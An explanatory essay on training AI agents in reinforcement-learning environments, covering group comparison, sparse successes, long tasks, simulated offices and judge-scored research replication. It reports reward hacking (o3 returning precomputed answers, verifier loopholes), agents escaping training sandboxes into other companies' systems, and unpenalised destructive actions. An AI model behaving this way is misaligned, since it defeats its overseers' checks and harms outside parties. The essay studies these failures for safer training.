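| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Rare successes and rare failures both have a large effect. Wang and colleagues give the same formula, but they did not divide by the standard deviation in their runs because doing so exaggerates small differences when the scores in a group are nearly equal.

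Group comparison can also teach a model habits that nobody planned. In Wang and colleagues' runs, the model learned to combine several actions in one turn, such as opening a menu and choosing a command, which shortened its attempts by 33–45%. It probably learned this because attempts that ran out of turns scored worse than those that finished. It rarely combined actions when it needed to see the result of one before choosing the next.

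### When every attempt fails

If all the attempts in a group fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from them. An agent that succeeds 1% of the time has only an 8% chance of at least one success in a group of eight (1 − 0.99⁸). It would need about 300 attempts for a 95% chance. *Explorer-Zero* (2026) shows that the group has to grow roughly in proportion to 1/p, where p is the chance of success, so a task with a tenth of the chance of success needs a group about ten times as large.

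*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) demonstrates the problem in an experiment where a model must guess a passcode made of coloured buttons. When the code was green-blue-red, the model got it right in 60% of attempts before training and 100% within eight updates. When the code was red-red-green, none of 256 attempts succeeded, and the success rate stayed at zero. A person would keep track of the failed combinations and try others, but group comparison keeps no record of them, so the model can keep repeating the same wrong guesses.

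*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion for a small web agent. Training raised the agent's success rate by 22 points on ten tasks where some of its varied attempts already did better than its usual approach, but the same method brought no improvement on tasks it had mastered.

Developers choose tasks that are neither too hard nor too easy for the model. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted the model to succeed at least 2–3% of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts, and one suggested dropping a task once the success rate reached about 70%. As the model improves on easier tasks, it begins to succeed at some that it previously always failed.

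Other methods try to learn from failed attempts. *Explorer-Zero* gives credit for completed subtasks, so two failed attempts can get different scores. If each failed attempt is equally likely to complete zero, one or two subtasks, the chance that all eight in a group get the same score is about 1 in 2,000. *Learning from All-Failed Groups via First-Visit Coverage in Long-Horizon Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares what the agents did during their failed attempts, not just how the attempts ended.

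Hints can help a model reach its first success on a task. *Rationale-Guided Policy Optimization* (2026) calculates the benefit of giving hints on some of the model's attempts. If the model succeeds 1% of the time alone and 20% with a hint, four attempts of each kind have a 61% chance of including a success, compared with 8% for eight attempts without hints. But someone must know enough about the solution to write a useful hint, and that gets harder as the agent approaches the limits of what people can do.

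### Tasks that take weeks

Because errors compound, long tasks tend to have very low success rates at first. In an example from *E3-TIR* (2026), an agent that gets each step right half the time completes a ten-step task about once in 1,000 attempts.

Long tasks make the problem worse. Suppose an agent needs a week to finish a project and succeeds 1% of the time. A group of eight attempts takes eight weeks of agent time, and there is a 92% chance that all eight fail and the model learns nothing. A group of 300 would probably include a success, but it would take almost six years of agent time for one comparison.

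Running the attempts in parallel does not remove the wait. Wang and colleagues' models went through 1,000 updates in five days, or about one every seven minutes. If each update took a week, 1,000 would take 19 years. Developers can start new attempts before the old ones finish, but the model then learns from an older version's behaviour.

A single score at the end of a week-long project is also hard to learn from. If the project fails because of one bad decision on the second day, basic group comparison makes all the agent's other actions less likely, including days of good work. Checks along the way can help, but only if the developer knows in advance what good progress looks like.

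For these reasons, developers mostly train agents on tasks of minutes or hours and rely on the skills carrying over to longer ones.

### What an environment leaves out

A short task with a clear answer is easy to reset and score, but much of the work that people still do for agents is not.

Some results arrive too late to use in training. A new price may bring in customers this week but drive them away over the next six months. A simulation can compress those months into minutes, as the simulated shops do, but its customers behave as its designer expected. Developers could instead use historical cases whose outcomes are known. But a company records only what happened after the price it chose, so if the agent chooses a different one, nobody knows what would have happened.

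Agents can train in simulated workplaces, including ones with customers who have aims of their own. Mehta and colleagues at the data company Surge AI built CoreCraft, a simulated retailer of computer parts with simulated customers, more than 2,500 records and 23 tools. It reproduces some of the untidiness of office work. In one task, an agent had to find all the November orders for a product with a search tool that returned at most ten results. GPT-5.2 got exactly ten and treated the list as complete. A language model can also simulate a whole office. In *Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (2025), an agent's score on tasks involving three programs rose from 27.3 to 34.5 after training in an office that a model made up as it went along. Training in the real software raised the score less. But simulated customers are less inventive than the office shop's real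 ones, and a model simulating an office can be wrong about how a program behaves.

Vague goals are also rare in training, partly because quality control removes them. Wang and colleagues' filters rejected tasks with harmful ambiguity, since a verifier can't score an attempt fairly if the instruction has several reasonable meanings. Their agent had an action for asking the user a question but could not use it during practice, so it got no training in when to ask. This may help explain why agents so often guess. Barber and Denain report growing demand for environments where an agent talks with a user over several turns.

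Irreversible damage is hard to represent in training because resetting the environment undoes everything. An agent that deletes a customer's files during training faces no consequence unless the verifier deducts points. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their verifiers can't distinguish a careful edit from a destructive series of actions that ends in the same state. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026) describes copied websites that also log the agent's actions. A verifier could use the log to penalise a message sent to the wrong person even if the agent later deleted it, but someone still has to anticipate each kind of damage.

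### Practice in designing experiments

Some work, such as choosing a good experiment, has no answer that a program can check. The Next Web's *Ex-DeepMind researchers raised $50M to build AI* reports that a start-up called Inherent wants to build AI that works out which scientific questions are worth asking.

In *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research*, Falck, Sabri and colleagues (2026) removed results figures from 100 published papers and had an agent called Faraday reproduce them. Faraday had one hour and a seventh of a GPU for each figure. Many of the original experiments were far too large for that, so it had to design smaller ones that still tested the same claims. It also had to work out details that the papers left out. This gave Faraday practice in designing experiments, but the original researchers had already chosen the questions.

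Faraday is a fairly small model that uses a much larger one, GPT-5.5, as a coding tool. In one task, a neural network had to learn to produce a regular on-off signal. When training failed, the coding tool tried to build the network by hand, which could have produced the right picture without showing that a network can learn the signal. Faraday stopped it and found a way to train the network.

An AI judge scored each attempt against criteria that Claude Opus 4.7 had written for the task without seeing the original figure. The judge, a coding agent running on GPT-5.5, spent up to ten minutes inspecting the work and, if necessary, rerunning the code. It scored the attempt on resemblance to the original figure, support for the paper's claim, faithfulness of the experiment, use of computing time and scientific honesty. Falck and colleagues averaged three judgments for every attempt. They also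 had the judge estimate how much each turn had contributed, so that one bad decision would not count against the other turns.

The judge was consistent, but it agreed only weakly with experts. Falck and colleagues tested it on tasks where it disagreed most with a simpler judge. Its rank correlation with human experts was 0.19, meaning the judge and an expert put two attempts in the same order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Two experts agreed with each other about 65% of the time, and two runs of the judge about 83%. The experts' own disagreement limits how closely any judge could match them, but Faraday was still learning to score well with a judge whose rankings were only loosely related to theirs.

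According to the judge, Faraday did better than both Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on 73% of the machine-learning tasks it had trained on and 60% of new tasks from other sciences. Human experts examined 41 attempts by Faraday that the judge had rated much better than the other two systems' attempts, and they preferred Faraday's in 29 cases. This supports the judge's ratings where it saw a large difference, but doesn't show that experts would prefer Faraday on average.

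Faraday also did better than GPT-5.5 on 19 of 20 invented tasks that changed a paper's claim or its data. These tasks are closer to original research, but nobody had compared the judge with experts on them.

### Reward hacking

Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing what the task was meant to require. The spreadsheet verifier shows how easily a verifier can allow this. It checks the new formulas but not the original employee numbers, so an agent could erase those and still score 1. It also accepts a formula that pads every number to six digits, because it only checks for five zeros in a row. An agent has no obvious reason to do either, but training would not discourage it.

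METR measured the problem in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). OpenAI's o3 model cheated in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at a set of AI research tasks. In one task, it was supposed to write a faster program, but instead it found and returned the correct answer that the scoring software had already calculated. On a larger set of mostly software tasks, it cheated in only 0.7% of attempts. One likely reason for the difference is that it could often see the scoring code in the research tasks. Barber and Denain report that models have since become better at avoiding such cheating, but the people they interviewed still considered resistance to cheating the most important quality of an environment.

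Training can go wrong even with a fairly accurate verifier if real successes are rare. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* cites work by Cui and colleagues in which a verifier's accuracy rose from 84.7% to 92.9% when it could run its own checks on the computer instead of relying on screenshots. Suppose such a verifier misjudges 7% of successful attempts and 7% of failed ones, and the agent succeeds in one attempt out of 100. The verifier will then approve about eight attempts, of which seven are failures, so the model will learn mostly from attempts that were wrongly approved.

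The survey *Work Agents* (2026) recommends planting errors in finished work to see whether a verifier catches them. It also suggests using exact checks for critical values and an AI judge for the rest. The exact checks matter because AI judges alone can be far too lenient. One accepted two to three times as much freelance work as people did.

Rewarding an agent for exploiting its environment can have consequences beyond a wrong score. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* reports that OpenAI found its own training had sometimes rewarded such exploitation.

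### OpenAI's training pause

In 2026, agents left their test environments and entered other companies' systems, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI responded by pausing reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for deployment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) also attributes the slowdown to early evidence that its upcoming Astra model might reach the company's "Critical" level of ability in cyberattacks. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold after the two weeks, while smaller runs continued.

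OpenAI then required stronger isolation for any code that a model writes, and it separated risky work from the internet so that one breach would not be enough for a model to get out. It also extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning with tools for models above a certain capability. If the monitoring system flags a likely breach of a critical boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. OpenAI estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

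Despite these changes, agents again got out of a secure environment, and OpenAI paused training again in September, according to Kahn's *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026). KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that OpenAI resumed training its most advanced models in October and barred internet access during that training.

Agents trained without the internet depend more on copies of real software. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), for example, AI agents build local versions of office tools, including their error messages, and fill them with documents, while a reviewing agent checks that names, figures and dates agree. These copies are safer than the open internet, but they can omit surprises that an agent will meet after release.

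Isolation only limits the damage an agent can do during training. If the verifier rewards the agent for getting around a restriction, the agent may keep doing so when it works in a real office. OpenAI says it is therefore also improving its scoring to detect and discourage behaviour that exploits weaknesses in graders, tools or oversight.

### Are more environments enough?

Many developers are betting that more and better environments will make agents reliable at a much wider range of work. Nobody can build an environment for every job, so skills must carry over to tasks the agent has not practised, and the evidence so far shows that some do.

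| Trained model | Gain on new tasks of the kind it practised | Gain on other tests |
|---|---|---|
| *CUA-Gym*, smaller model | 7.6 points | 3.7 points |
| *CUA-Gym*, larger model | 10.4 points | 2.0 points |
| CoreCraft | 11.4 points | 4.5, 7.4 and 6.8 points |

The tests differ in difficulty, so the gains are only roughly comparable. CoreCraft's largest gain elsewhere was on another customer-service test, as one would expect if skills carry over best to similar work. Surge AI sells training environments, so it has an interest in showing that they work.

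Skills can carry over to somewhat longer tasks too. Faraday was trained only on one-hour tasks, but it did better than Claude Opus 4.8 on five of eight larger replications that Falck and colleagues expected to take up to eight hours. Eight tasks are too few to establish this firmly, and even an eight-hour task is much shorter than one that takes several weeks.

It is less clear whether developers should add more environments or more practice in each. Wang and colleagues found that drawing about 3,000 example attempts from 80 environments instead of ten helped modestly. Doubling the number of attempts across the 80 environments helped more. They conclude that more practice can't replace variety, but they did not test twice as much practice in the original ten. Mechanize's *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute* argues for spending more on each task instead of generating many cheap ones. Barber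 and Denain cite the company's estimate that training uses about $2,400 of computing per task, so a poor task that costs $200 could waste much more than that in computing. Mechanize builds such tasks itself, but the arithmetic is sound if the estimate is right.

David Silver and Richard Sutton, two leading reinforcement learning researchers, argue for a larger change in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They want agents to learn continuously from the consequences of their actions over months or years, instead of from separate short tasks. The score would come from measurements in the world, such as a user's resting heart rate or exam results, and the user's feedback would help decide which measurements matter. An agent could then discover methods that no human judge would have thought to reward.

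Learning during deployment would address some of what training environments leave out. A shop agent would eventually see which prices drove customers away, and it would deal with real people instead of a designer's idea of them. But it could not try the same week eight times from the same starting point, so it would need another way to tell whether a good month was due to its prices or to the weather. Its mistakes would cost real money. Customers could also teach it bad habits, as Anthropic's employees might have done if Claudius had learned permanently from every discount they talked it into. Agents can hack real-world measurements too. For example, a health agent might find it easier to persuade its user to wear the heart monitor only while resting than to improve the user's health.

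A model that keeps learning also poses a safety problem, because it may behave differently a month after the developer tests and releases it. The developer would have to keep testing it, or collect its experience and release improvements in batches, as Waymo does with its driving software.

Some companies already take a middle course by turning real work into new practice tasks. Barber and Denain mention that the maker of the code editor Cursor can use its customers' data this way. This keeps the ability to reset a task and try it repeatedly, and adds problems that a designer would not have invented. It still can't show what would have happened if the agent had acted differently from the person in the record.

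More environments will probably continue to close the gap for work that takes hours and ends in something a program can check. Models trained on more of Wang and colleagues' tasks kept doing better, with no sign of levelling off at 12,000. The case for a new way of learning is stronger for projects that last months and have disputed goals, because group comparison needs many finished attempts and an agreed score. None of the transfer tests above included such a project, so they give little reason to expect that practice on short tasks will be enough.
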